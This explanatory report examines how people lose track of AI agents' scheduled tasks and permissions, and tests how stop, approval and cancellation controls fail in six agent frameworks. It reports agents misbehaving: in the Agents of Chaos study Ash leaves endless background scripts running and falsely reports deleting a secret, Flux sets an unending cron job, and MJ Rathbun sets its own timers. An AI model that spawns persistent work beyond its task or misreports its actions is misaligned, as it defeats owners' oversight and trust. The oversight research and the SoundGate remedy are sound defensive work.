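Anthropic points developers to two other kinds of schedule for work that should last longer than a week. One, the *cloud task*, runs on Anthropic's servers even when the user's laptop is closed. It can start at a set time, when another program calls it, or when something happens on GitHub, such as a proposed code change. The seven-day limit doesn't apply to cloud tasks, which are still a research preview.

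By default, a new cloud task can read from and write to every service the user has connected to Claude. Someone who wants a weekly summary of code changes may also be giving the task access to their Slack account and project tracker. To prevent this, they have to open the advanced settings and remove the services one by one. Anthropic advises users to include only the services a task needs, which would be easier if the form started with none selected.

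The task also acts under the user's name. Its code changes carry the user's GitHub identity, and its Slack messages come from the user's account. This solves Shambaugh's problem of finding a responsible person, but a colleague who gets a strange message may not realise that a scheduled task sent it. Even if they do, they can't pause the task, because it belongs to the user's individual account.

Cloud tasks can run at night, when there is normally nobody to approve their actions. Anthropic's usual solution is "auto mode", in which a separate model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the user. The decision is therefore left to a model in most cases, but a run still stops to ask the user in some, for instance if the user has set a rule that requires it or the separate model has blocked too many actions. Anthropic also tells Claude to treat the saved instruction as an assignment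 and not as consent to particular actions. This is reasonable because the user wrote the instruction before anyone knew what the run would encounter.

Several events can switch a cloud task off, and they differ in how it comes back:

| Event | Effect on the task | What must happen before it runs again |
|---|---|---|
| The user turns off the task's switch | It keeps its settings but doesn't run | The user turns it back on |
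| A one-time task finishes | It turns itself off | The user sets a new date |
| GitHub is disconnected for up to 72 hours | It skips its runs | The user reconnects, and the task resumes by itself |
| GitHub is disconnected for longer | It turns off | The user reconnects and turns the task back on |
| The account reaches its usage limit and has no extra credits | Anthropic rejects further runs | The usage period resets |
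| The user pauses the subscription | Anthropic puts the task on hold | The user reactivates the subscription and turns the task back on |
| An organisation's owner turns off the feature | All members' tasks stop | The owner turns the feature back on |

The 72-hour rule keeps a brief lapse in the connection from ending a task, but it could surprise someone who disconnects GitHub to stop one, because the task starts again if they reconnect the next day for unrelated work. Turning off the task itself is safer because it stays off.

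The organisation-wide toggle is the only option in the table that a colleague can use, and only if they are an owner of a Team or Enterprise account. It stops everyone's existing tasks and prevents new ones, which is useful if the feature itself has become dangerous but excessive for stopping one member's faulty report. Enterprise organisations can also limit the feature to certain roles, which is narrower but still affects more than one task.

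To find out what a task did, the user has to open the run, because the label in the task's history is not enough. "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without reporting a failure. If the user archives a successful run, its label changes to "Cancelled", so a run with that label may have sent every message it was supposed to send.

### Closing the laptop

The second alternative is a *local task*, which runs on the user's own computer, and only while Claude's desktop app is open and the machine is awake. Shutting the lid prevents further runs only until the computer wakes. The app then checks the past seven days for missed runs and starts one catch-up run for the most recent. Anthropic warns that a task meant for 9 a.m. might run at 11 p.m. Someone who shuts a laptop to stop a misbehaving task could see it start again when they open the lid, unless they pause it first.

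Local tasks can stall while waiting for permission. To avoid this, Anthropic suggests running a new task once by hand and choosing "always allow" for each request. These approvals become standing permissions, granted when the user most wants the task to work. The task's page lists them and lets the user revoke them, so they are easy to find alongside the schedule that uses them.

A local task can change its own schedule only if the user starts the run by hand and approves the change each time. The agent MJ Rathbun had no such limit and could set new timers, so an expiry date would have done little to restrain it.

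### What ChatGPT counts as inactive

ChatGPT has had a page called Scheduled since June 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant* describes it as one place to view, pause, edit or delete tasks. The page also shows when each task will run next. OpenAI's tutorial *Set up scheduled tasks* has readers schedule a daily briefing and ends by telling them to pause it if they were only practising, which is probably how many forgotten tasks start.

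OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* lists a limit of three active tasks on the Free and Go plans, five on Plus, ten on Business and Edu, and fifteen on Pro and Enterprise. Free users can run a recurring task at most once a day, and paying users at most once an hour. A user at the limit has to pause or delete a task, or wait for one to finish, before adding another. This gives users a reason to look at their task list, while Claude Code's limit of 50 loops per session gives them little reason to do so. ChatGPT's cap doesn't restrict how long tasks can keep recurring, so five hourly tasks on a Plus account could run a total of 43,800 times in a year.

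Tasks that respond to events can run far more often. A new email, a Slack message or activity on GitHub can start one, and a user's event-triggered tasks can together run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. The owner doesn't control the pace because it depends on when other people send messages or act on GitHub.

The Scheduled page is useful but incomplete. Automations in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, are separate. If a user shares a task, each recipient who schedules it gets an independent copy, and deleting the shared link doesn't stop those copies. The page may also list a task the user didn't set up, because connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature can automatically create a weekly update. OpenAI's help page has an entry for users who want to know where that update came from.

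A task can pause even if the user doesn't pause it, for example because the user has deleted or archived its chat. It can also pause to wait for the user's approval, which OpenAI says may be required for sending a message or changing data in another service. If the user has forgotten the task, it stays paused at that request. In the same situation, a Claude cloud task in auto mode could continue if the separate model allowed the action.

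How much this protects a ChatGPT user depends on their settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that app permissions determine when ChatGPT can read from a connected account or act on it. Tightening them leaves the account connected until the user disconnects the app, a separate step described in OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*. For the agents that companies build in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *ChatGPT workspace agents for enterprise and business* lists "Always ask" as the default for actions that change something, although an agent's builder can sometimes choose "Never ask".

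The tutorial's daily briefing relies on a weaker safeguard, a sample instruction that asks for the briefing "without sending messages or changing events". This is only a request to the model, like Yue's instruction to wait.

Inactivity is the vaguest reason for a pause. OpenAI's help page states that a task may pause "if it is inactive", but it is unclear how this applies to a task that runs every morning. News reports from June interpret the rule in two ways. The Decoder wrote that tasks pause if the user goes inactive, which would mean that anyone who opens ChatGPT every day should be unaffected. CMOtech wrote that unattended tasks may pause after a period of inactivity, in which case even a daily user could have a task paused if they ignore its results.

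The second interpretation is probably closer. In *Scheduled task paused automaticaly*, a bug report posted on OpenAI's forum before the June redesign, a user says a daily website check kept pausing with the message "Too many unread executions". The user had opened the notification and read the result in the chat every day, and suspected that only views in a separate panel counted as reading. The error message shows that ChatGPT once counted unread results and could miscount them. One person's report can't establish the current rule, though, and OpenAI's help page gives no number of unread results or days.

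Unread results are a reasonable sign that nobody is watching a task, unless its benefit appears somewhere else. Someone who has ChatGPT label their email sees the labels in Gmail, so while the labelling works they have no reason to open the report on each run. A rule that pauses tasks with unread results could therefore pause this one even though it is working well.

### Dots and Muse

A person chooses the time or event that starts a scheduled task. Dots, OpenAI's always-on assistants, also look for work on their own. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes what OpenAI calls proactive research, in which a dot reads the user's connected apps in the background with tools that can't change anything. In one early test, a dot found that its user had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice by itself, and sent it after the user approved.

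A dot therefore reads in the background without needing approval each time, whereas the invoice waited for a decision. The user partly determines which actions need approval by choosing what a dot may do on its own. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes two further controls: Custom Rules that the user writes and a separate check before a dot acts. A forgotten dot that can only read is mostly a privacy problem, but one with permission to send things is closer to Ines's assistant.

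Dots are harder to forget than a silent timer, because even an unwelcome text from one reminds the user that the agent is still on. Since late October, some American users have been able to exchange text messages with their dots, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the dot also texts them first when it has something relevant.

The user can pause a dot at any time, and can disconnect an app to keep the dot out of that account. A dot stays signed in to a website after an approved login, so someone who wants to keep it out of a shop for good should also clear the cookies.

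When dots launched on September 29, Enterprise employees could use them only if an administrator enabled access. From November 18, OpenAI made them available by default unless an administrator opted out. Each employee still has to create their own dot, but can now do so without an administrator having taken any action.

Meta's assistant, Muse, launched in the United States on September 8. It has its own browser and cloud computer, and it can buy things. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* reports that Muse asks the user before it sends an email or spends money.

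Muse also has a second agent, Sentinel, which runs separately on the same machine and must approve everything Muse does before it reaches the internet, according to Meta's description in Gear Live (2026). Sentinel can check actions while the user is asleep and unable to press an approval button. But it only decides whether each action may proceed, and a user may want to stop an agent whose actions are all permissible. In that case, users can reduce Muse's access to each connected app and see what it has done in an audit trail, but it is less clear how they can pause Muse altogether.

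### When a needed task ends quietly

Stopping tasks automatically also does harm. Later in the forum thread, a user complained that ChatGPT "voluntarily decided when to stop running a scheduled task" and that scheduling should work like cron, the timer that MJ Rathbun used. The complaint is fair, because a scheduled task should keep running even when its owner stops checking on it.

A scheduled agent is less predictable than a cron job, which runs the same program every time and does roughly what it did the day before. The agent interprets its instructions afresh on each run, using whatever emails or web pages it finds, and the company behind it may have changed the model since the last run. A year of successful runs is therefore weaker evidence about the next one than it would be for an ordinary program.

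A task's silent ending matters more when its owner is unlikely to notice. If Ines's seven o'clock mail job expired, she would see unanswered enquiries by lunchtime, but the reordering job could be inactive for weeks before she ran out of clay. The worst case is a task that reports only when something has changed, such as one that watches for a recall notice on a kiln. It sends nothing when there is no recall and nothing after it has been paused, so Ines would assume in both cases that the kiln had not been recalled.

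Expiry should therefore depend on what a task is allowed to do. A task that only reads and reports does little damage if forgotten, and its owner may badly need it to continue. A task that sends, posts or buys things can do harm on every run, so requiring renewal makes more sense. Anthropic's products don't follow this pattern. Session loops end after a week, although the developer is often still working in the same window. Cloud tasks start with write access to every connected service and run unattended, but they have no such limit. This is understandable because people choose cloud tasks for jobs that have to last, but owners are more likely to lose track of a task the longer it lasts.

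Most of the harm from expiry comes from tasks ending without notice, which is easy to fix. A message a day before the end, with a button to renew, would protect the recall watch and take the owner a few seconds. Pausing is also better than deleting, because the owner can restore a paused task with one tap, whereas a Claude Code loop has to be set up again. If reminders come too often, people will renew without looking. A useful reminder would list what the task had done since the last renewal, such as 212 enquiries answered and three orders placed, so that Ines could decide whether she still wanted it.

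## How people lose track of what they have authorised

Nobody seems to have measured how often people forget an agent's scheduled tasks or the permissions they have given it. Two papers from 2026 cover related questions. *Let the Agent Do It?*, based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, time and fatigue. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reviewed 21 papers and open-source systems. Few of the research systems let users edit or revoke a permission after granting it, although most commercial agents do.

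Researchers could easily measure how well people keep track of what they have authorised by asking them to list everything their assistant does on a schedule and every account it can reach, then comparing the answers with the settings pages. Providers could count the tasks whose results nobody has opened for a month, much as ChatGPT once counted unread results. Until someone publishes such figures, the evidence must come from experiments with live agents, records of how developers supervise them, and older studies of people's apps and subscriptions.

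People can lose track in at least four ways, which need different remedies.

| What goes wrong | In Ines's studio | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| She forgets that a task exists | The photo trigger posts something after months of silence | A reminder that lists what is active |
| She forgets what a task may do | The mail job can still delete messages, a permission she added for one clean-up | Expiry of permissions that go unused |
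| She ignores its reports | A weekly summary of orders goes unread | Renewal, so that the task ends unless she answers |
| The person responsible is gone | The part-time helper who set up the clay orders has left | A named owner, with someone to take over |

### Tasks that the owner never asked for

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in early 2026 trying to break six live agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw around the clock. Each had its own virtual machine, with almost unrestricted use of it, as well as email accounts and access to a shared chat server. The researchers wanted to find out which failures can happen, and did not try to estimate how often they do.

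In one case study, a researcher who didn't own the agents tried four times to trap them in an endless loop. Two attempts failed. When the researcher asked an agent called Ash to watch its files until they stopped changing, Ash waited about three minutes and finished. A confused conversation between Ash and another agent, Flux, ended on its own after about six minutes.

The other two attempts left something running. In one, the researcher asked Ash to keep writing the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that file in case it went out of date. Ash passed the job to two background scripts with no end condition and reported "Setup Complete!" When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly answered that the scripts would waste resources and be hard to kill later, but it left the existing two running and offered to build a larger version. In the last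 attempt, the researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days, and the owner didn't intervene for more than a week. Flux also set up a cron job with no end date to check for new messages from Ash.

Those nine days used only about 60,000 tokens, the units in which providers bill for text. That much text is roughly the length of a short novel and probably cost very little, so the bill would not have alerted the owner.

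The owner never asked for these tasks, so this wasn't a case of forgetting. A reminder that lists only what the user has scheduled would miss Ash's two scripts, which ran outside OpenClaw's timers. A useful list therefore has to come from the machine and the connected accounts. The agent's description of its work can't safely replace that list. In another case, Ash reported that it had deleted a secret, but its owner could still see the email in the mailbox.

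Owners can also overestimate how independently agents are acting. The researchers designed the loop experiment after an owner noticed two agents replying to each other, panicked and took one down. A person had actually been prompting the agents every few messages.

The study is weak evidence about ordinary use because the participants were trying to cause trouble. OpenClaw's timers were also so buggy at the time that scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the agents rarely gave themselves ongoing work unless somebody told them to. Still, the requests that left permanent processes behind were fairly mundane, and an owner could easily make one without expecting anything to keep running after the conversation ended.

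### Permissions that people don't remember giving

In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared people's memory of the apps they had allowed into their Google accounts, such as games and calendar tools, with their account settings. These apps hold a token much like the one that lets an agent read someone's mail, but the same comparison is missing for agents.

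In spring 2021, researchers asked 432 people whether they recalled ever giving an app access to their Google account. For a second survey, 214 of them installed a browser extension that read the list of authorised apps from their Google settings. Of these 214, 95 had answered "no" or "unsure" in the first survey, and 52 of those 95 (55%) had authorised at least one app.

The extension then showed people up to three of their own apps: the oldest, the newest and one chosen at random. Of the 143 participants who had any apps, a third saw at least one they could not recall authorising, and 49% saw at least one they hadn't known could reach data in their account. The rates per app were lower, with people remembering that they had authorised between 74% and 81% of the apps.

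People recalled their oldest app slightly more often than their newest, though the difference was not statistically significant. Half of them had used the oldest one within the past week, so forgetting may depend more on disuse than on the app's age. Some participants had deleted an app from their phone and wrongly assumed that this ended its access to their account. Four in five said they rarely or never reviewed the list.

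These figures don't apply directly to agents. The participants were fairly young, and many of the permissions were minor. The most common one let an app edit the person's Google Play Games activity. Someone who talks to an agent every day is also unlikely to forget that it exists. But a forgotten permission could matter more with an agent, because an agent may find a new use for it, while an ordinary app does what its developers programmed.

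Standing permissions seem to build up quickly with agents. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets Claude run certain commands without asking. The share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules are much broader than they look. For example, a rule that lets Claude run any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete or upload files. A developer could remember writing that rule and still not know how much it authorised.

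The Google study is also the closest thing to a test of reminders, because taking part was itself a reminder. Among participants with apps, 43% wanted to remove at least one, and after visiting the settings page, about half of all participants said they would change something. The researchers didn't check whether they did. When asked how often Google should email a reminder, 55% chose once a month and 37% once a year. These are stated preferences, mostly from people who never or rarely open the list they already have, and survey participants tend to give answers that sound responsible.

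The case for expiry after disuse is somewhat better, although no trial has tested it either. People who had used an app within the past month had 5.9 times the odds of wanting to keep it, so automatic expiry would probably remove many apps that people would remove themselves. Balash and colleagues suggest such expiry and note that Facebook introduced a similar policy after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a quiz app collected data on millions of people.

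Each of an agent's permissions should expire separately. Ines's assistant uses its mail access every morning, so if its permissions expired only when it was inactive, it would keep its permission to delete messages even if it had used that permission only once.

### Approving less and interrupting more

People can also lose track of an agent while they are sitting in front of it. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (McCain, Millar and colleagues, 2026) is an Anthropic study of this, based on records from Claude Code, which at the time asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By around 750 sessions, over 40% did.

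More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds.

The researchers interpret this as a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a more sceptical view, noting that even experienced users let more than 90% of steps pass without intervening.

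Most steps presumably need no correction, so that figure doesn't prove neglect. The increase in interruptions isn't proof of vigilance either, because people who turn off approval requests can no longer object by refusing one. Interrupting becomes their main way to object, so they might do it more often even while paying less attention. The reasons for interrupting also varied. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the tool more from the start than those who gave up on it.

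The evidence that people stop reading approval requests is stronger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of requests, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, the approval rate was 97%. Most requests are probably harmless, so users could be right to approve nearly all of them.

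Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

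Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were also not protecting their own files, and people working on their own projects might be more careful. Even so, the decline during a session is consistent with fatigue. Claude Code users still seem to think about larger decisions, since they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

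Both readings are probably partly right. People do approve with less care, and some of them watch the work instead. But watching requires somebody to be there, and the figures on automatic approval and interruption come from interactive sessions. They don't measure how well people supervise a task that runs at seven in the morning while they are asleep.

People could write their own standing rules instead of constantly approving actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared this approach with approving each action and with automatic review, in a study of everyday tasks for people without a software background. The results cast doubt on the reasonable expectation that users' own rules would give stronger control.

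### Reports and bills that nobody reads

A user who isn't watching an agent depends on its reports, and there can be too many to read. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises Anthropic's study of its own workforce, which found that even non-technical employees would need more than half the work week to read everything their agents wrote. These are unusually heavy users, whose agents worked six hours for every hour that they did. Someone who receives a single morning briefing could easily read it, but research on subscriptions suggests that many people would eventually stop reading it.

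A subscription resembles a scheduled action in that it continues until someone cancels it. The monthly charge on a card statement serves as a brief report. When a bank replaces the card, subscribers usually have to give the seller new details, so they have to decide whether to keep paying for something that would otherwise have renewed by itself. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used these card replacements to study ten popular American services, with a large card network's records from 2017 to 2021 and a final sample of about 635,000 subscriptions.

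For all ten services, far more people dropped out in the month their card changed than in the months around it. A new card number doesn't affect how much someone enjoys a newspaper or a streaming service, so many of those who left had probably been paying for something they no longer wanted.

To explain this pattern, the economists modelled subscribers who no longer value a service but keep paying until they happen to reconsider it. The estimated chance of reconsidering in an ordinary month averaged 18% and ranged from 4% to 50% across the services. At 18%, a subscriber reconsiders about once every five or six months, and roughly 30% of subscribers go half a year without doing so. Sellers' revenue was 87% higher on average than it would have been if everyone had reconsidered every month.

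The card records don't show whether subscribers weren't paying attention or knew about the charge but found cancelling too much trouble. A second model, based only on that trouble, also fits the data and puts the extra revenue at 120%. Einav and colleagues think inattention is probably the larger cause but call the evidence circumstantial. Some subscribers may also have wanted to stay but not got around to entering the new card number.

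The comparison with subscriptions could understate or overstate the problem for agents. A subscription costs money every month, which gives people a reason to review it. A forgotten permission usually gives them no such reason until something goes wrong, so they may reconsider it even less often. On the other hand, sellers benefit when cancelling is awkward, whereas pausing a task in ChatGPT takes a moment once the user has found the right page.

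Requiring renewal is a good remedy for unread reports. Ines's orders continue if she never opens the weekly summary, but they stop if she never answers a renewal request. Einav and colleagues use a model, rather than a trial, to estimate that requiring an active choice every six months would cut the extra revenue from inattention by 45%. The rest would remain because people can lose interest soon after one decision and keep paying until the next.

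Two other studies they cite come closer to a test. In one, subscribers whose payments had failed were 70% more likely to cancel. The other, a field experiment with a European newspaper, varied whether a subscription renewed or ended automatically. Fewer people signed up when it renewed automatically, so at least some people foresaw that they might not get around to cancelling. Some people might likewise be more willing to give an agent a task if they knew the task would end by itself. Neither study shows how people would treat renewal requests from an agent, though. The testers' lapses are a reason to send such requests rarely, and Claude Code users' readiness to reject whole plans is a reason to ask about the whole task.

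### When the person responsible is gone

The studies of apps and subscriptions can't show what happens after an owner disappears, because they exclude shared and abandoned accounts. Balash and colleagues accepted only sole owners of Google accounts, and Einav and colleagues left out card accounts that went a month without a transaction. Both choices were sensible for the studies' purposes.

The endless conversation between Ash and Flux is a mild version of the problem. The researcher who started it had no administrative control over the agents, and the owner who had that control hadn't asked for the conversation. In a company, this separation between request and control can become permanent when an employee leaves and the agent keeps running.

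Naming an owner means reminders and complaints can go to a specific person, but no trial seems to have tested whether this helps. The name also goes out of date when that person changes jobs, so naming an owner works better when combined with renewal. If the helper who set up Ines's clay orders has left, a reminder sent to the old address achieves nothing. If a renewal request goes unanswered, the orders stop, and Ines then has to decide who is in charge of them.

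## A test of stop controls in six agent frameworks

When a person rejects an agent's action or cancels its run, whether the agent stops depends on the software it runs on. Many developers build agents on a *framework*, a library that passes requests to the model, runs the tools, and supplies controls for approval, cancellation and time limits. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. Each framework let through at least one action that its controls appeared to rule out.

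In the inbox incident, nobody could tell whether the model had disregarded Yue's instruction or never received it. Khan avoided that uncertainty by leaving the model out of his main tests. Each test was the smallest program that could show one kind of failure. Its tool wrote a line to a log when a real tool would have sent the email or captured the payment. He decided beforehand what would count as a failure, so the log showed whether the failure had occurred. Tests like these show that the framework is the cause of a failure, but not how often it happens in practice.

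### Four expectations

Khan held the frameworks to four expectations:

- While a run waits for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
- An action that a person rejects never takes effect.
- Resuming a run doesn't repeat an action that has already taken effect.
- Once the software reports a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

No framework formally guarantees all four. Khan inferred them from the names of the controls, the documentation and published advice to developers. The maintainers of LangGraph, the framework he studied most closely, tell developers that they can "pause graph execution at specific points", and the graph is the whole set of steps, not one branch. He therefore describes the failures as a mismatch between what people are led to expect and what happens, and leaves the maintainers to decide which are bugs. That is fair to the maintainers,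 but the distinction matters little to a user whose rejected payment went through anyway.

### A refund and an email in the same step

Suppose a customer writes to Ines that a $60 bowl arrived broken. Her assistant decides to refund the $60 and email the customer that the money is on its way. Ines has put an approval gate on refunds but not on emails. Neither action needs the other's result, so the framework runs both in the same step.

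The refund waits at the approval gate, but the email has no gate, so it goes out. The framework passes the approval request to Ines only after the step has finished. She looks at the customer's photograph, sees that the bowl isn't one of hers, and rejects the refund. The money stays in her account, but the customer already has an email promising the refund.

Ines could not have prevented this by answering faster. In every failing test, the second action finished before the framework returned control to any program that could deliver a decision. Khan also varied the pause in LangGraph from zero to two seconds, and the action went out in all 20 runs at each length. In a demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

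This email makes sense only if Ines approves the refund, but the program doesn't record that dependence. The framework arguably did nothing wrong, since she never asked to approve emails, and running independent actions together saves time. A stock check, for example, shouldn't have to wait for her decision about a refund, and Khan agrees that branches generally shouldn't block each other. The failure is worse when a developer puts the approval pause on one branch and the refund itself on another, because the refund then goes out while Ines is still looking at the photograph.

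To check that the result didn't depend on his own examples, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph. Each was a branching tree of three to eight steps, with one randomly placed approval gate and one to three actions that had effects.

| Position of the action | Actions that ran during the pause |
|---|---|
| On another branch, in the same step as the gate | 577 of 577 |
| On another branch, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
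| After the gate, on the gate's own branch | 0 of 363 |

The pattern has no exceptions because LangGraph works in rounds. It runs all ready tasks at once, finishes the round even if one branch has asked for approval, and starts no new round until it receives an answer.

This suggests that a developer who lays out a workflow in advance can easily fix the problem by putting the email after the approval on the same branch. Moving the email to a later step on its own branch would hold it during the pause, but it could still go out after Ines had rejected the refund. The fix is harder to apply when the model chooses the actions as it goes, because the developer doesn't know which ones will end up in the same step.

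### Repeated actions after an approval

LangGraph saves its progress between steps but not within them, so when a person answers an approval request, it reruns the paused step from the beginning. Suppose one step emails the supplier to reserve some clay and then asks Ines to approve the order. When she approves, the step starts over and the supplier gets the same email again. If the step made a card payment instead of sending an email, the card would be charged twice.

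LangGraph's documentation describes this behaviour, so a developer who has read it can put the email after the approval or in its own step. A framework can also prevent the failure, as LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK do by keeping a record of finished work and not repeating it.

Khan also reported a related bug to LangGraph's maintainers. If the program crashes while saving its progress, it may repeat a finished action on one computer and not on another, even when the crash happens at the same point. A developer could easily miss it by testing on a machine where it doesn't appear. Several other developers reproduced the bug.

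### Effects after a cancellation or timeout

Whether a cancellation works can depend on how the framework runs the tool. In Python, some tools are *asynchronous*, which means they regularly return control to the framework, and a cancellation can take effect when they do. Other tools block while they wait for something, such as a bank's reply, and usually run in a separate *thread* alongside the main program. The framework can stop waiting for that thread but can't prevent it from continuing to run.

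In all five Python frameworks, a tool running in a thread still took effect after the framework reported that the run was cancelled. Khan also tested three of these frameworks with asynchronous tools, and all three stopped those tools cleanly. In LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even asynchronous work continued, because a JavaScript program has no way to interrupt it. A user who presses "cancel" cannot tell which kind of tool is running.

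The same problem occurs outside these six frameworks. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes it in Crewroom, a desktop program for running agents that Joshi developed. After a Ctrl+C during a 30-second command, Crewroom immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command still finished and took effect in all three trials. Killing Crewroom's engine outright, as Yue did with the processes on her Mac mini, stopped the command in all three trials. The evidence comes from very few trials of one developer's program, but it points to a further danger, because someone who reads "aborted" may reasonably start the task again and cause the effect twice.

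The frameworks differ most on timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a run in the versions Khan tested, so he used an ordinary Python deadline. Both reported a timeout before the effect occurred. CrewAI let the work run past its deadline and reported the timeout only after the effect had occurred. The OpenAI Agents SDK stopped asynchronous tools on time and rejected time limits on tools it couldn't interrupt. This may annoy developers, but it is probably the best of these designs because they learn about the problem while writing the program rather than after a payment has gone through.

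### Results by framework

"Failed" in this table means that Khan reproduced the failure, and "clean" means that he tested for it and it didn't occur.

| Framework | Action beside an approval gate | Repeat after resuming | Cancelling a tool in a thread | Cancelling an asynchronous tool | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Failed | Failed | Failed | Clean | Failed |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Failed | Clean | Failed | No result | Clean |
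| Microsoft Agent Framework | Failed | Clean | Failed | Clean | Failed |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Failed | Clean | Failed | Clean | Clean, or refuses to set the limit |
| CrewAI | No approval before actions | No result | Failed | No result | Reports the timeout only after the effect has landed |
| LangGraph.js | Failed | Failed | Not applicable | Failed | Failed |

The approval failure appeared in all five frameworks that have an approval gate before actions. In each, rejection came too late to stop the action beside the gate. The five results aren't fully independent, because LangGraph.js is a translation of LangGraph, so they cover four separate designs. CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run. Khan doesn't count this as a failure, since CrewAI has no approval gate to fail, but feedback after a payment is a poor substitute for prior approval.

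Some frameworks in the table already avoid the repeats and some of the late effects. None avoids the approval failure, and Khan explains why it is hard to fix. A framework could make every action in a step wait for the approval, but it would lose the speed of running them together. Otherwise, it has to check each action against the pending decision just before the action takes effect, which none of the five does.

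Sturdier software solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, an engine for long-running business processes that records each finished action. Temporal didn't repeat actions after a pause, but an action on a parallel branch still ran while another awaited approval, and actions could still take effect after a cancellation or timeout. Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that a wait on one branch pauses the others, and it warns that tools must cooperate for a cancellation to work.

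### How often agents run into the approval failure

To test whether real models would trigger the failure, Khan connected four of them to LangGraph. He gave them three tasks likely to trigger it and ran each one 100 times per model. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the consequential action took effect during the approval pause. This happened in 133 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek's model.

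The models differed only in how they planned. Whenever a model requested the consequential action and a harmless lookup in the same turn, the action went through during the pause. DeepSeek's model never requested both in the same turn. Further runs with GPT-4o gave similar results, with 121 failures in 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 in 300 on LangGraph.js.

The 215 runs, about 18%, show how often these models create the conditions for the failure on tasks that Khan chose because they brought out the problem. His test program also put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another, which is the worse version of the refund example. In his random workflows, an action placed after its own approval always waited. The 18% is not a failure rate for agents in use, since the runs don't measure how often developers build agents in which those conditions matter.

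In more ordinary tasks, the models usually made changes one at a time. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude used tools in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Both models often looked up several things at once and then acted one step at a time. Of the 71 turns that included an action that might need approval, none also included a lookup. GPT-4o combined two or more such actions in 9 of its 52 turns of this kind, and Claude never did.

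This habit offers limited protection because it depends on the task. Khan also gave GPT-4o five jobs, chosen because they naturally involve two changes, such as releasing new software and notifying the team. GPT-4o requested both changes in the same turn in all 500 runs. Jobs with several changes, such as a refund followed by an email, are not unusual. In τ-bench's reference answers, 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks require at least two changes. Newer models may combine actions more or less often.

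A developer can enforce the habit instead of relying on it. The agent supplied with τ-bench keeps only the first action of each turn and discards the rest, so no other action from that turn can run while the first waits for approval. This slows the agent, but the delay would hardly matter to someone like Ines, whose assistant handles a few refunds a month. The limit wouldn't help in a workflow whose fixed branches run at the same time regardless of what the model requests.

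Khan found 13 public bug reports that fit his categories, on the issue pages of three projects. Six concern repeated actions, two concern runs that continued after cancellation, and five concern approval requests on parallel branches. None of those five describes an action that went out while somebody was deciding, although this failure has been demonstrated. It may be rare, or people may not notice it. A user who rejects a refund, for example, may never learn that the email went out first.

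Khan tested only open-source software that he could run and inspect himself, so his results don't show how hosted commercial platforms behave. The maintainers may have fixed some of the failures since July.

### A checkpoint outside the framework

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool does anything with an outside effect, it sends SoundGate the name of the run, a label for the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then works through these checks in order:

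1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released an action with this label in this run, it refuses the action as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses the action.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action, and the tool goes ahead.

A thread can keep working after its run is cancelled, but SoundGate refuses its request to send or pay. When LangGraph repeats a step, SoundGate blocks the second email to the supplier because it has the same label as the first. The faults remain in the framework, but SoundGate keeps them from affecting anyone outside it.

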